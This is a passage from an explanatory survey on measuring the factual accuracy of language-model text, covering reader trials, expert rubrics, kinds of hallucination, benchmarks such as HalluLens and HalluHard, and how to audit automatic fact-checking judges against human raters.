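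Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, ran trials in the United Kingdom in which people researched political issues with either a chatbot or internet search. Knowledge increased by almost exactly the same amount with both, even when the researchers told the chatbots to be more persuasive, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The trials had 2,858 participants, so this is fairly strong evidence that chatbots did no worse than search on these issues. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, also included a group with no outside help. On crime rates and vaccine safety, people who used ChatGPT learned more than this group and about as much as people who used Google.

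Counting correct answers can miss differences in how deeply people understand a subject. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, asked 194 people to list arguments for and against a proposal, such as making school uniforms compulsory. They then researched it with a search engine or a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini and listed arguments again. Chatbot users added 2.77 new arguments on average and search users 2.58. On a four-point scale for the reasoning behind their opinions, the groups scored 2.82 and 2.85 respectively. Neither difference was significant, although chatbot users spent about eight minutes on the research and search users five and a half.

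The sample was only large enough to detect moderate differences, and the topics were so familiar that participants may have had little left to learn. The count also credited any distinct new argument, even if it rested on a false claim. An earlier study by Melumad and Yun, with 10,462 participants, was less favorable. According to Yu and Karatoprak Ersen, it found that people who learned from a model's summaries developed shallower knowledge than people who searched the web, and gave advice that others were less likely to adopt. A chatbot may therefore teach people as many facts as a search engine but leave them less able to explain the subject to others.

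### Rubrics written by experts

Trials with readers are slow, so evaluators often ask experts to list in advance the criteria a useful answer should meet. A judge can then mark an answer against this list, called a rubric, one criterion at a time. A rubric resembles a coverage checklist with importance tiers, but its criteria can also concern advice, clarity or reasoning.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, applies this approach to medical conversations. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote its 48,562 criteria, which cover accuracy, completeness, communication, context awareness and instruction following. Each criterion adds or subtracts points. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) notes that a criterion can check whether the answer refers the patient for more urgent care when appropriate. An answer about chest pain could therefore be entirely true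 and still lose points for not telling the patient to call an ambulance. Most of the conversations are synthetic, however, so the criteria reflect what physicians think patients need in situations that few real patients described.

Other rubrics cover long research reports. For *ResearchRubrics* (2025), one expert drafts each prompt and its criteria, a second helps improve them, and a third reviews them last. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) puts the set at 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria, or about 26 per prompt. *LifeSearch* (2026) has 4,014 criteria for about 200 everyday and professional tasks. About 40% of them specify a number, an event or a named document, which makes them easy to check. For recommendations, the criteria allow different choices and test whether each one meets the user's constraints. Both benchmarks are for systems that search the web, so their scores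 also depend on how well a system finds sources and are weak evidence of what a model has in parametric memory alone.

A criterion such as "explains the method clearly" leaves a lot to the judge's interpretation. *ExecRubrics* (2026) cites earlier research on assessment showing that raters interpret vague criteria inconsistently or fall back on their overall impression. For an explanation of Sugeno's method, a better criterion would be "explains how the controller combines the outputs of several rules". Even a precise rubric records only what experts expect to help, so it can't show that a student who read the explanation could use the method.

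### What people do with the text

Few studies directly measure how well people perform with model-written text, and few of those use articles or explanations that the model wrote from memory. The closest studies measure how well people answer questions with a chatbot's help or understand a text that a model has rewritten.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgment from the MMLU exam. Some participants answered each question alone and then again after chatting with GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. These participants corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

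Whether this helps overall depends on how much people know beforehand. If those rates were the same for everyone, a group that started with 50 correct answers out of 100 would finish with 72. A group that started with 90 would correct about 5 wrong answers, change 9 right answers to wrong ones, and finish with 86. Stronger participants would probably change fewer right answers than this, but experts could still do worse even when the average score rises.

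The models' own scores were a poor guide to how much they helped people. GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama when the models answered alone in free text, but the gap between their users was only 5 to 9 points. One reason is that people did not ask the exam question as written. In only 34% of conversations did the person roughly copy the question, get an answer and submit it. Others left out information that the model needed. Chang and colleagues found that when GPT-4o always answered a question correctly alone but its user got it wrong, the model had given the user the right answer in only 36% of cases. Most of these questions require reasoning more than recall, so the results may not carry over to factual articles. But they suggest that a model could write a better text for an evaluator's carefully worded prompt than for a real user's.

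*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people understood a fixed text. A version of Google's Gemini rewrote 31 difficult passages in simpler language, and 4,563 people read originals, simplified versions or both. They then answered multiple-choice questions that the researchers had written without seeing the simplified versions. The simplified text raised accuracy from 44.3% to 48.2%, with a margin of error of a little over two points. The gain was 14.6 points for biomedical articles. The overall gain was about the same when people could not look back at the text, so it did not depend on finding the answer there more quickly.

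This design suits explanations well, because it assigns readers at random and tests what they understood instead of whether they liked the text. Guidroz and colleagues also excluded people with an education in the subject, who might have answered from their own knowledge. But Gemini worked from existing passages. A trial of text a model writes from memory would also have to check the facts, because readers could understand an explanation that is false.

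People are not good at filtering out such errors themselves. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants saw a model's answer to a difficult question, without an explanation or sources. They agreed with the model 67.2% of the time when it was right and 78.2% of the time when it was wrong. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, which made the wrong answers unusually tempting, so the gap might be smaller on ordinary questions.

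Those errors concerned what the person had to decide. Much less is known about errors elsewhere in a text. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), which examines a model's feedback on statistics exams, distinguishes mistakes that students can easily spot from convincing but wrong explanations. It assumes that these explanations do more lasting damage, but doesn't measure what students learned from them.

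Tests can also give opposite results depending on whether people take them with the AI's help or afterward without it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports that people judged news items 21 points more accurately while an AI was helping them. By the fourth week, however, their unaided accuracy on new items immediately after a session had dropped by 15.3 points. Most of the decline was in recognizing false items, perhaps because people had come to rely on the AI to catch them.

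A direct test of CONNER's main finding would be to give each student one of three explanations of Sugeno's method: a correct one, one with the wrong year of publication, and one with a mistake in how the controller combines its rules. The students would solve the same control problem without the text, and a week later take a quiz on everything they had read. The wrong year would probably not affect their solutions to the control problem, but some students would repeat it in the quiz.

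## Finding which errors a model makes and where

Two explanations of fuzzy control can have the same factual precision when one gives the wrong year of publication and the other misstates how the controller combines its rules, because each contains one refuted claim. Someone who wants to correct the model, or decide when to rely on it, needs to know which mistake it made. With each verdict, the evaluator therefore records the kind of error, how well known the subject is, where in the text the claim appears and, in a conversation, which answer it comes from.

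### Kinds of error

| Kind of error | Example | Measure that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented entity | A description of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist | Prompts about invented subjects, with a count of how often the model declines |
| Wrong detail | Sugeno received his award in 2011 (it was 2010) | Factual precision |
| Confusion of two entities | A biography of Dick Hanley with one man's birth year and another's death year | D-FActScore |
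| Invented reference | A citation to a paper that nobody wrote | A search for the cited work, matching its author, title and year |
| Outdated fact | The Tokyo games of 2021 were the latest Summer Olympics | Dated evidence, with the same question asked again later |
| Omission | An explanation of fuzzy control that never describes how the rules combine | Coverage |
| True but misleading statement | A rule from one of the UK's four nations, with no mention that the others differ | A checklist item for the missing condition, or a careful human reader |

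Factual precision reliably measures only errors of detail. If a model invents a bookshop, most of its claims about the shop can be neither confirmed nor refuted, so the evaluator should check whether the shop exists before checking its opening hours. An omission leaves no claim to check, and a statement can be misleading even if each of its claims passes a check.

Evaluators should compare error rates as well as counts. Suppose a model's texts contain 300 dates, 30 of them wrong, and 20 names of collaborators, 10 of them wrong. The model makes three times as many errors on dates, but its error rate is 10% for dates and 50% for collaborators.

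Knowing what kind of error a model made doesn't tell us its cause. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), physicians examined the errors that remained in models' medical answers and attributed 64–72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or the timing of events, rather than to missing knowledge. It is hard to be sure of this from the wrong answer alone, but asking the model for the underlying fact in a separate question can help. If it gives the fact correctly, missing knowledge is an unlikely explanation.

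### Contradicting the input, the training data or the world

HalluLens, the benchmark by Bang and colleagues, sorts errors by what the text conflicts with. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the input or adds something the input doesn't support. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data. A false statement is a factuality error, which may or may not be a hallucination.

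They illustrate this with the Olympics. Suppose a user supplies a document saying that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, then asks where the document says they took place. The answer "Paris" is true but contradicts the document, so it is an intrinsic hallucination. If a model given no document says that the latest games were in Cape Town, that is an extrinsic hallucination, because Cape Town has never hosted them. The outdated answer "Tokyo" is a factuality error but not a hallucination.

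The two kinds of error have different remedies. A model can avoid an extrinsic hallucination by declining to describe the Storyhouse bookshop. Declining to answer the Olympics question would leave the user no better informed, but giving the model a recent document could correct the outdated answer.

But outsiders usually can't inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues assume that the data include Wikipedia, and their test of longer answers checks each claim against Wikipedia pages. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, object that a model may have learned a claim from another source, so a mismatch with Wikipedia does not show a mismatch with the training data. In practice, the test of longer answers works much like an ordinary factuality test that uses only Wikipedia as evidence. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes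 the standard more cautiously, as knowledge that the model "is expected to have encountered" in training.

### Rare subjects

To measure the effect of rarity, an evaluator needs to rank subjects by how familiar they are likely to be. Bang and colleagues used harmonic centrality, which is high for a Wikipedia page that other pages can reach through few links. They divided pages into ten bands by this measure, drew 500 pages from each band, and had a model write a short question about each page.

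GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet gave wrong answers more often on the rarest subjects. Llama 3.1 405B's error rate stayed fairly level, but it declined more often as subjects became rarer, so counting only errors among attempted answers would miss much of the effect of rarity on Llama. Over the whole test, Llama declined 57% of the questions and was wrong on 27% of those it answered, while GPT-4o declined 4% and was wrong on 45%. GPT-4o still gave more correct answers overall (53% of all questions, compared with 32%). The companion test of longer answers leaves out the five rarest bands because too many refusals would leave little text to check, so it can't show how accurate long answers are on those subjects.

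These models date from 2024, and newer ones do very well on familiar subjects. Fan and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the error rate of GPT-5 models on LongFact prompts can be as low as about 1%, even without web search. To test less familiar subjects, they asked models 350 short questions about little-known or invented artworks and papers. For example, they asked for the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by the artist Abir Karmakar, and which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", which does not exist. The models were more likely to give a wrong answer when the item was real but obscure, and to decline to answer when it was invented.

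Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure work leaves a few traces in the training data, enough to prompt a guess but too few to support a correct answer. They did not test this explanation. But the obscure items had recorded answers, so the judge could establish that a response was wrong, which makes this better evidence of error than the growing share of undecided claims in LLMpedia. Even so, the BeQu results show that models don't reliably spot invented subjects.

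Models can also make more errors in less common programming languages. Fan and colleagues counted coding answers that used a package, function or argument that does not exist. GPT-5 without extended reasoning made such an error in 29% of its answers about Python, which is very widely used, compared with 62% for Elixir and 63% for Scala. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 20%, 23% and 29%. A language's rarity can therefore affect one model much more than another, which an overall error rate would not show.

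### Errors that later sentences build on

A language model builds on its own mistakes as it continues a text. If it writes that Sugeno trained in the United States, the next sentence might name an American university and the one after that a supervisor there. Researchers call this snowballing. In 2023, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, by Muru Zhang and colleagues, showed that ChatGPT and GPT-4 sometimes gave a wrong answer and then justified it with false statements. When asked about those statements separately, the models could often identify them as false.

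Snowballing complicates factual precision because one mistake can produce several refuted claims. For the invented American training, the evaluator could mark the country as the original error and the university and supervisor as errors that depend on it. A model that makes ten separate mistakes could have the same precision as one that makes two mistakes that each lead to others, but the first model's text would need changes throughout, while the second's would need only two passages replaced.

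A simple check for position effects is to divide each text into fifths and compare the share of refuted claims in each. Min and colleagues found lower precision in the later parts of biographies, and ul Islam and colleagues found that models answered questions less accurately when the questions came later in a combined request. Snowballing is one possible reason. Another is that later claims may be harder, since biographies usually begin with a person's nationality and profession, which are well documented, and continue with more obscure details.

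The evaluator can separate these explanations by asking about each later fact in a fresh conversation. If the model then gets it right, something about the longer text probably caused the mistake. A more direct test is to correct an early error by hand and have the model continue from there. If the later errors disappear, the early error probably caused them.

### HalluHard

Errors can also spread from one answer to the next in a conversation. HalluHard tests this with 950 opening questions: 250 each about legal cases, published research and medical guidelines, and 200 about coding. The research questions come from paper abstracts, half from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000. After each of the first two answers, another language model reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question, so each conversation has three answers.

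Outside coding, the model must cite a source for each factual statement. The judge extracts claims that come with a citation and asks two questions about each:

1. Does the cited work exist, with the details that the model gave?
2. Does the work fully support the claim?

The judge answers the two questions by searching the web up to five times, and it can open full pages and PDFs. A claim fails if either answer is no. For example, one claim, with a citation to the real SimpleQA paper, is that the quiz covers time-sensitive knowledge. The claim fails because the quiz excludes such questions.

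Fan and colleagues used 100 conversations from each of the three cited domains and sampled up to five claims per answer. The percentages for these domains are shares of claims. For coding, they used all 200 conversations and calculated the share of answers with at least one invented package, function or argument. The average in the last column combines both kinds of percentage.

| Model | Research | Medical | Legal | Coding | Average |
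|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 85.6% | 44.8% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 29.6% | 29.2% | 33.0% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 75.3% | 74.0% | 33.5% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 52.6% | 48.8% | 35.6% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.1% | 85.9% | 46.0% | 31.7% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Reasoner | 88.6% | 88.1% | 55.7% | 74.6% | 76.8% |

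Web search halved Claude's average error rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter, with the largest gains on research and medical questions. With search, Claude did slightly worse on coding and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal questions, but those differences of two to three points could be due to chance. The newest models in the test came out in December 2025, so later ones may do better.

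The 84% error rate for Claude's claims about research counts a true claim as an error if the model gets the year of the cited paper wrong, or if the paper supports only part of the claim, so it is not the share of claims that were false. Without search, the model has to recall both the fact and where it appeared, and many people who know a fact could not cite a source for it from memory. The judge also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, it agreed with two human annotators 88% of the time on whether the source supported the claim.

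Search is much better at preventing bad references than at ensuring that a reference supports the claim. The next table divides the claims about research into three groups. The middle column is the total error rate that Fan and colleagues report minus the reference failures they report.

| Model | Reference missing or incorrect | Correct reference, claim not fully supported | Passed both checks |
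|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |

With search, GPT-5.2 gave far fewer bad references, but the share of its claims that cited a real work that didn't fully support them barely changed. For Claude, that share halved. The kinds of sources the models chose may explain part of the difference. Claude more often cited encyclopedic pages, while GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers, many of them PDFs that the models couldn't open from a search result. A model working from a paper's title and abstract can easily get the details wrong.

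Error rates rose over the three answers on legal, research and medical questions. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes, and point to incorrect references that the models repeated. In the research conversations, GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning repeated 34 of the 166 incorrect references from its first answers (20%), while Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (4%).

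Repeated references alone therefore explain little of the rise for Claude, though a model can also build on a mistake without citing the same source again. The follow-up questions may also have been harder. In the legal conversations, the instructions called for specific questions about precedents, cases or principles, which probably led the model towards more obscure material. Error rates fell in the coding conversations, where follow-ups tended to narrow the task, for example to fixing a single function. This suggests that the content of the questions matters as well as the number of turns. Giving the model the same follow-up after a corrected first answer would show how much of the rise comes from earlier mistakes.

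### Answers that change from one day to the next

HalluHard tests a model within one conversation, but a chatbot can also give different answers to the same question on different days. In August 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that several models gave it misinformation about fake content and false claims circulating online, both before and after it had written about them. Publishing a correction therefore did not reliably fix the answers.

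The charity Full Fact began asking leading chatbots the same questions every day. Its *A benchmark for AI to build trust* sets out five criteria: factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. An answer is consistent if it stays materially the same over time and across different wordings of the question.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports the first results after ten weeks of questioning chatbots daily. Staff assessed repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. However, some chatbots presented old policies or figures as current, and several gave a single answer where the rules differ between the UK's four nations. Answers were clearly inconsistent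 in a handful of cases, including one where a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

If a chatbot is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday, an evaluator who tests it once will record either a failure or a success, depending on the day. The effect on the total score depends on how many questions have unstable answers. If *pᵢ* is the chance of a correct answer to question *i*, and the answers vary independently, the standard deviation of a single run's score on *n* questions is

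√(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / n.

Suppose a chatbot always answers 18 of 22 questions correctly and has an even chance of getting each of the other four right. Its daily score could range from 82% to 100%, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. Two equally good chatbots could easily differ by six points in a single run. Averaging 70 daily runs would reduce the standard deviation to about half a point if the days were independent, but the result would still apply only to those 22 questions.

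A larger test gives a steadier average. When Bang and colleagues ran their quiz three times, with 5,000 newly written questions each time, the scores had an average standard deviation of about one point, so one run is enough to compare models that are several points apart. But a steady average doesn't make any particular answer dependable, and a person who asks about asylum support usually sees only one answer.

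Repeating a question also helps show why an answer changed. If the answer varies across ten tries within an hour, the cause is probably randomness in how the model generates text. If it stays the same all day and changes overnight, the company may have updated the chatbot, or a web search may have returned different pages. An evaluator can tell these causes apart only by saving the date, the model version and any retrieved pages with each answer.

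## Testing the score against human judgement

To produce an automatic score, a program splits the text into claims, finds evidence and judges each claim. It can make mistakes at every step. An evaluator can estimate how many mistakes it makes by having people judge a sample of the same claims, which is called an audit.

### Choosing the claims and instructing the raters

If a program accepts 90% of claims as supported, a random sample of 100 will contain only about ten rejected claims, too few to show how often the program rejects a claim wrongly. The evaluator should therefore draw equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims. Preferably, no more than one should come from each text, because claims from the same text often share an error.

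Two people then label every claim without seeing the program's verdict or each other's labels. A rater who knows that the program accepted a claim may check it less carefully. If the raters read the same search results as the program, the audit tests only how well the program judged those results, so testing whether it found the right evidence requires raters to search for themselves.

Raters need rules about dates and sources, or they will disagree for reasons that have nothing to do with the claim. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had three professional annotators label 1,913 claims from models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. The annotators judged each claim as of a stated date, using evidence only from a fixed list of 1,397 web domains. If one annotator found a passage that settled the claim and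 another found nothing, the first annotator's verdict stood. The work cost about $7.50 per claim, so an audit of 300 claims would cost about $2,250.

The annotators also marked whether each claim answered the question directly. A quarter did, and all six models that Niwa and colleagues tested as judges were less accurate on those claims than on the supplementary ones. An audit that ignores the importance of claims will therefore mostly test a judge on supplementary ones, on which it may be more accurate.

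### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of claims that both raters label the same way. This share can be high by chance. If both raters accept nearly every claim, they will agree on most of them even if neither reads them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

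*Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) provides a small example. Two people judged whether a note that users had written to correct one social media post also applied to another post. They labeled 186 pairs:

| | Second rater: applies | Second rater: does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: applies | 117 | 27 |
| First rater: does not apply | 21 | 21 |

The two raters agreed on 138 pairs (74.2%), choosing "applies" for 117 and "does not apply" for 21. The first rater chose "applies" for 77.4% of all pairs and the second for 74.2%. By chance, both would choose "applies" for 0.774 × 0.742 = 57.4% of pairs and "does not apply" for 0.226 × 0.258 = 5.8%. Expected agreement is therefore 63.3%, and kappa is (0.742 − 0.633) / (1 − 0.633), or about 0.30. If both raters had used the two labels equally often, the same 74.2% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.48.

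Kappa can also make good agreement look bad. *SameFact* (2026), a test of how models respond to safety facts, reports a check in which two annotators both passed 118 of 120 items and disagreed on the other two. They agreed on 98.3% of items, but kappa for these counts is zero or slightly negative, because two annotators who pass nearly every item would agree about that often by chance. Evaluators should therefore publish the table of counts along with kappa.

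Fleiss' kappa is a related measure for three or more raters. When Song and colleagues tested the judging step of VeriScore, three people labeled the same 50 claims as supported, contradicted or inconclusive. All three agreed on 82% of the claims, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.73, which is commonly classed as substantial agreement. This suggests that people can do the task consistently when they read the same search results.

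### Accepted and rejected claims

A single accuracy figure for the judge doesn't show whether the score is too high or too low. Wrongly accepted claims raise factual precision, and wrongly rejected ones lower it. If the program accepts a share *a* of all claims, the audit gives a better estimate:

estimated precision = a × (share of accepted claims that raters confirm) + (1 − a) × (share of rejected claims that raters would accept).

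Suppose the program accepts 60% of claims, and the raters agree with 95% of its acceptances and 70% of its rejections. Precision is then about 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.69, so the program's score of 0.60 is nine points too low.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, start from the true labels instead. Let *q₁* be the chance that the judge accepts a claim that deserves it, and *q₀* the chance that it rejects a claim that doesn't. If the judge accepts a share *p* of claims, the corrected score is

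θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

If a judge accepts 90% of true claims (q₁ = 0.9) and rejects 70% of false ones (q₀ = 0.7), a model whose true precision is 50% would get a raw score of 60%, and one at 90% would get 84%, so a true gap of 40 points would appear as 24. For a judge with these error rates and a raw score of 30%, Lee and colleagues calculate that an evaluator needs about 200 human-labeled examples for a confidence interval narrower than ten points. Balancing the labeled sample by the judge's verdict distorts q₁ and q₀, so the evaluator has to weight the claims back to their original proportions before estimating them.

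The correction can make a comparison less accurate if the judge's error rates differ between models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured a judge's quality as q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are uninformative. On biology questions from a multiple-choice exam, one judge scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. In biology, applying one set of error rates to both models could make the better model look worse, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value. An audit used to compare models therefore needs to include claims from each model.

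### SAFE and the crowd raters

In 2024, Google DeepMind compared its search-based evaluator, SAFE, with human raters. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, SAFE agreed with crowd workers on 72% of about 16,000 facts. A second check of 100 disagreements found SAFE right in 76. SAFE cost about a twentieth as much as the human raters, and its developers wrote that language models could achieve "superhuman rating performance".

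The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker, not a real fact-checker. VentureBeat agreed that the claim would need a comparison with experts, and said the raters' qualifications, pay and working methods also mattered. Its article doesn't identify who settled the 100 disagreements, which matters because developers who settle them have an interest in the result.

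The evidence may also have favored SAFE. As Song and colleagues point out, its developers tested it only on the biographies from FActScore, which annotators had checked against Wikipedia, while SAFE searched Google. If a claim was true but missing from Wikipedia, a careful annotator could mark it unsupported while SAFE found support elsewhere. SAFE would then win the disagreement because it had more evidence, regardless of which judged better.

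The second check covered only disagreements, so it could not find mistakes that SAFE and the crowd workers had both made. If SAFE was right in 76% of all disagreements, it corrected the crowd workers on about 21% of the facts and was wrong on about 7%. Its accuracy on the other 72%, where the two agreed, is unknown. The study is good evidence that SAFE could replace crowd workers for this task at much lower cost, but it provides little evidence of how SAFE compares with experts.

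### What experts notice

Crowd workers may be a weak standard for factuality. The 2025 University of Massachusetts dissertation *Advancing AI Factuality via Comprehensive Evaluation* concludes that they often miss factual errors that experts reliably catch, and tend to favor superficial qualities such as conciseness.

For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history, to choose the better of two answers and explain why. They compared 50 of these explanations with 50 that crowd workers had written for an earlier project. Experts mentioned factuality 36 times and crowd workers 20 times. Experts chose an answer for its completeness 12 times and crowd workers 6 times. Crowd workers more often chose an answer because it was concise or specific. Both groups cared equally about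 whether an answer was easy to follow.

The two groups judged different questions and answers, and the experts' explanations were about three times as long, which gave them more room to mention any given quality. The counts therefore show what each group paid attention to but don't directly measure how many errors crowd workers missed, so the dissertation's wording is stronger than this comparison supports. Its claim is still plausible, because the crowd workers mainly checked statements against documents they had been given, and those documents covered only part of each answer.

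Experts also disagree with one another about which answer is better. In Xu and colleagues' study, agreement between experts, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, by Hwang, Naik and colleagues, found that pairs of experts ranking long research reports agreed on only 55% of comparisons. Some of the disagreement came from ties, and giving half credit when just one expert declared a tie raised agreement to 83%. Much of the rest arose because experts weighted relevance, coverage and citations differently.

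An overall preference is a poor test of a factuality score. Hwang and colleagues compared a model judge's coverage scores with experts' overall preferences, and the two favoured the same report about 25% of the time. When the experts rated coverage instead, agreement rose to about 60%. In a follow-up, people and the judge assessed the same claims and agreed on 69% of verdicts for citation recall and 75% for citation precision. The judge was usually more lenient.

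Hwang and colleagues recommend choosing raters to suit the purpose of the audit. Their model judge agreed with experts' overall preferences 65% of the time on questions near the experts' fields, and 57% of the time on questions the experts wrote themselves about topics they knew very well. These figures come from 60 and 75 comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, a judge that seems reliable to general readers could disappoint specialists.

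### DeepFact

Raters can also agree and still be wrong, because they may overlook the same mistake. One way to measure their accuracy directly is to hide claims with known answers among the claims they check. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) did this with PhD-level specialists, who checked AI-written research reports on questions from their own fields.

A quarter of the claims were hidden tests. The researchers made about four in five of these by inserting an error into a real sentence from a report, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. The rest were narrow statements that the researchers had confirmed against the cited source. Working alone, the experts were right on 60.8% of the tests.

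Someone who rejected every claim would have scored about 80% on this set, so the experts' low score comes mostly from planted errors they missed. Their accuracy on ordinary claims, most of which are correct, could be much higher. But experts are hired to find errors, and these had published in the field and knew that the batch contained hidden tests.

Huang and colleagues then had the experts review an AI agent's objections to the labels. The agent checked the same claims, and wherever it disagreed with the current label, it submitted a verdict with its evidence and reasons. The expert compared the agent's argument with the one for the current label, and changed the label only if the agent's was stronger. The researchers ran this process three times, with a better agent each time.

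| Round | Accuracy on hidden tests | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts label alone | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| First audit | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| Second audit | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| Third audit | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

After seeing an agent's arguments, the experts corrected a wrong label on 22.4% of the tests and gave up a right one on only 2.8%. On 13.3%, they kept a right label although the agent was wrong, so they did not simply defer to it. On another 11.2%, both were wrong, and none of those labels improved. This kind of audit can therefore remove errors that either the expert or the agent notices, but not errors they share. Some of the improvement may come from looking at the same claims again. Measuring how much would require a group that rechecked its own labels without an agent.

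The researchers also built DeepFact-Eval, a verifier that reads the whole report for context, searches for documents and asks follow-up questions about each one. Using GPT-4.1, it matched 83.4% of the benchmark's final labels and cost $1.16 per claim. The 83.4% isn't comparable with the experts' 90.9%, which applies only to the hidden tests. DeepFact-Eval was also the agent in the second and third audits, so the final labels may be biased towards its verdicts.

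Older tools did much worse on these reports. With GPT-4.1, SAFE matched 55.9% of the labels and VeriScore matched 52.5%. VeriScore marked only 37% of the supported claims as supported, because search snippets rarely contain enough information to confirm or refute a technical claim.

### An audit of VeriScore

An audit of simpler texts found the same tendency. In October 2026, Amatya, Setty and colleagues published *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, which compares five ways to train a model to be more accurate. They scored the trained models with VeriScore, so they also needed to know how reliable it was.

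They drew 300 claims, 50 from each of the five trained models and 50 from the untrained one. Two hundred came from biographies and the rest from answers to other factual requests. About half the claims had been accepted, and a model judge had labeled about half relevant. Two of the researchers labeled the claims independently, without seeing the automatic labels. For each claim they read the request, the surrounding sentences and up to ten search results, and they could answer that the evidence was inconclusive. Both judged that 24 of the 300 were not claims.

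The table counts undecided claims as unsupported, as VeriScore does.

| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore and the first rater | 80% | 0.58 |
| VeriScore and the second rater | 75% | 0.49 |
| The two raters | 78% | 0.50 |
| VeriScore and the raters' consensus | 84% | 0.65 |

VeriScore did about as well against each rater separately as the raters did against each other. The last two rows don't show that it is more reliable than a person, because the consensus includes only the 203 claims on which the raters agreed, which are probably the easier ones.

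On the consensus claims, VeriScore was right on 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, even though the raters had the same kind of web evidence. These wrong rejections probably make its precision scores too low.

The formula for accepted and rejected claims gives a rough estimate of the correction. VeriScore gave the untrained model's biographies a precision of 35%. Applying the audit's rates for accepted claims (97%) and rejected claims (35%) gives 0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35, or about 57%. The rate for rejected claims is based on roughly 80 claims, so sampling error alone puts the result anywhere from about 50% to 63%. The audit also mixed biographies with other texts and left out claims on which the raters disagreed. Even so, the correction is larger than any difference between the models that wrote full-length biographies.

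### Choices that change the score

Amatya and colleagues then rescored the same texts with different settings. When they stopped giving credit for supported claims that were irrelevant to the request, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on the other requests. The true drops are probably smaller, because the model that assessed relevance judged 99% of the claims it kept correctly but only 55% of those it removed.

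Changing the evidence had a greater effect. Precision on biographies fell by about 20 points when the evidence was each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Two of the trained models also moved from below the untrained model to above it in the ranking.

The choice of *K* in F1@K had almost as much influence. *K* is often set to the median number of claims per text. That median was 5 for one group of models, because several of them wrote one-word answers, and 29 for another. The same biographies from the untrained model scored 0.44 with *K* = 5 and 0.33 with *K* = 29.

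Two runs of VeriScore with the same settings extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the texts. Small differences between models' scores can therefore come from the claim extraction step, and testing the models on the same prompts doesn't remove that noise.

### Training a model to raise its score

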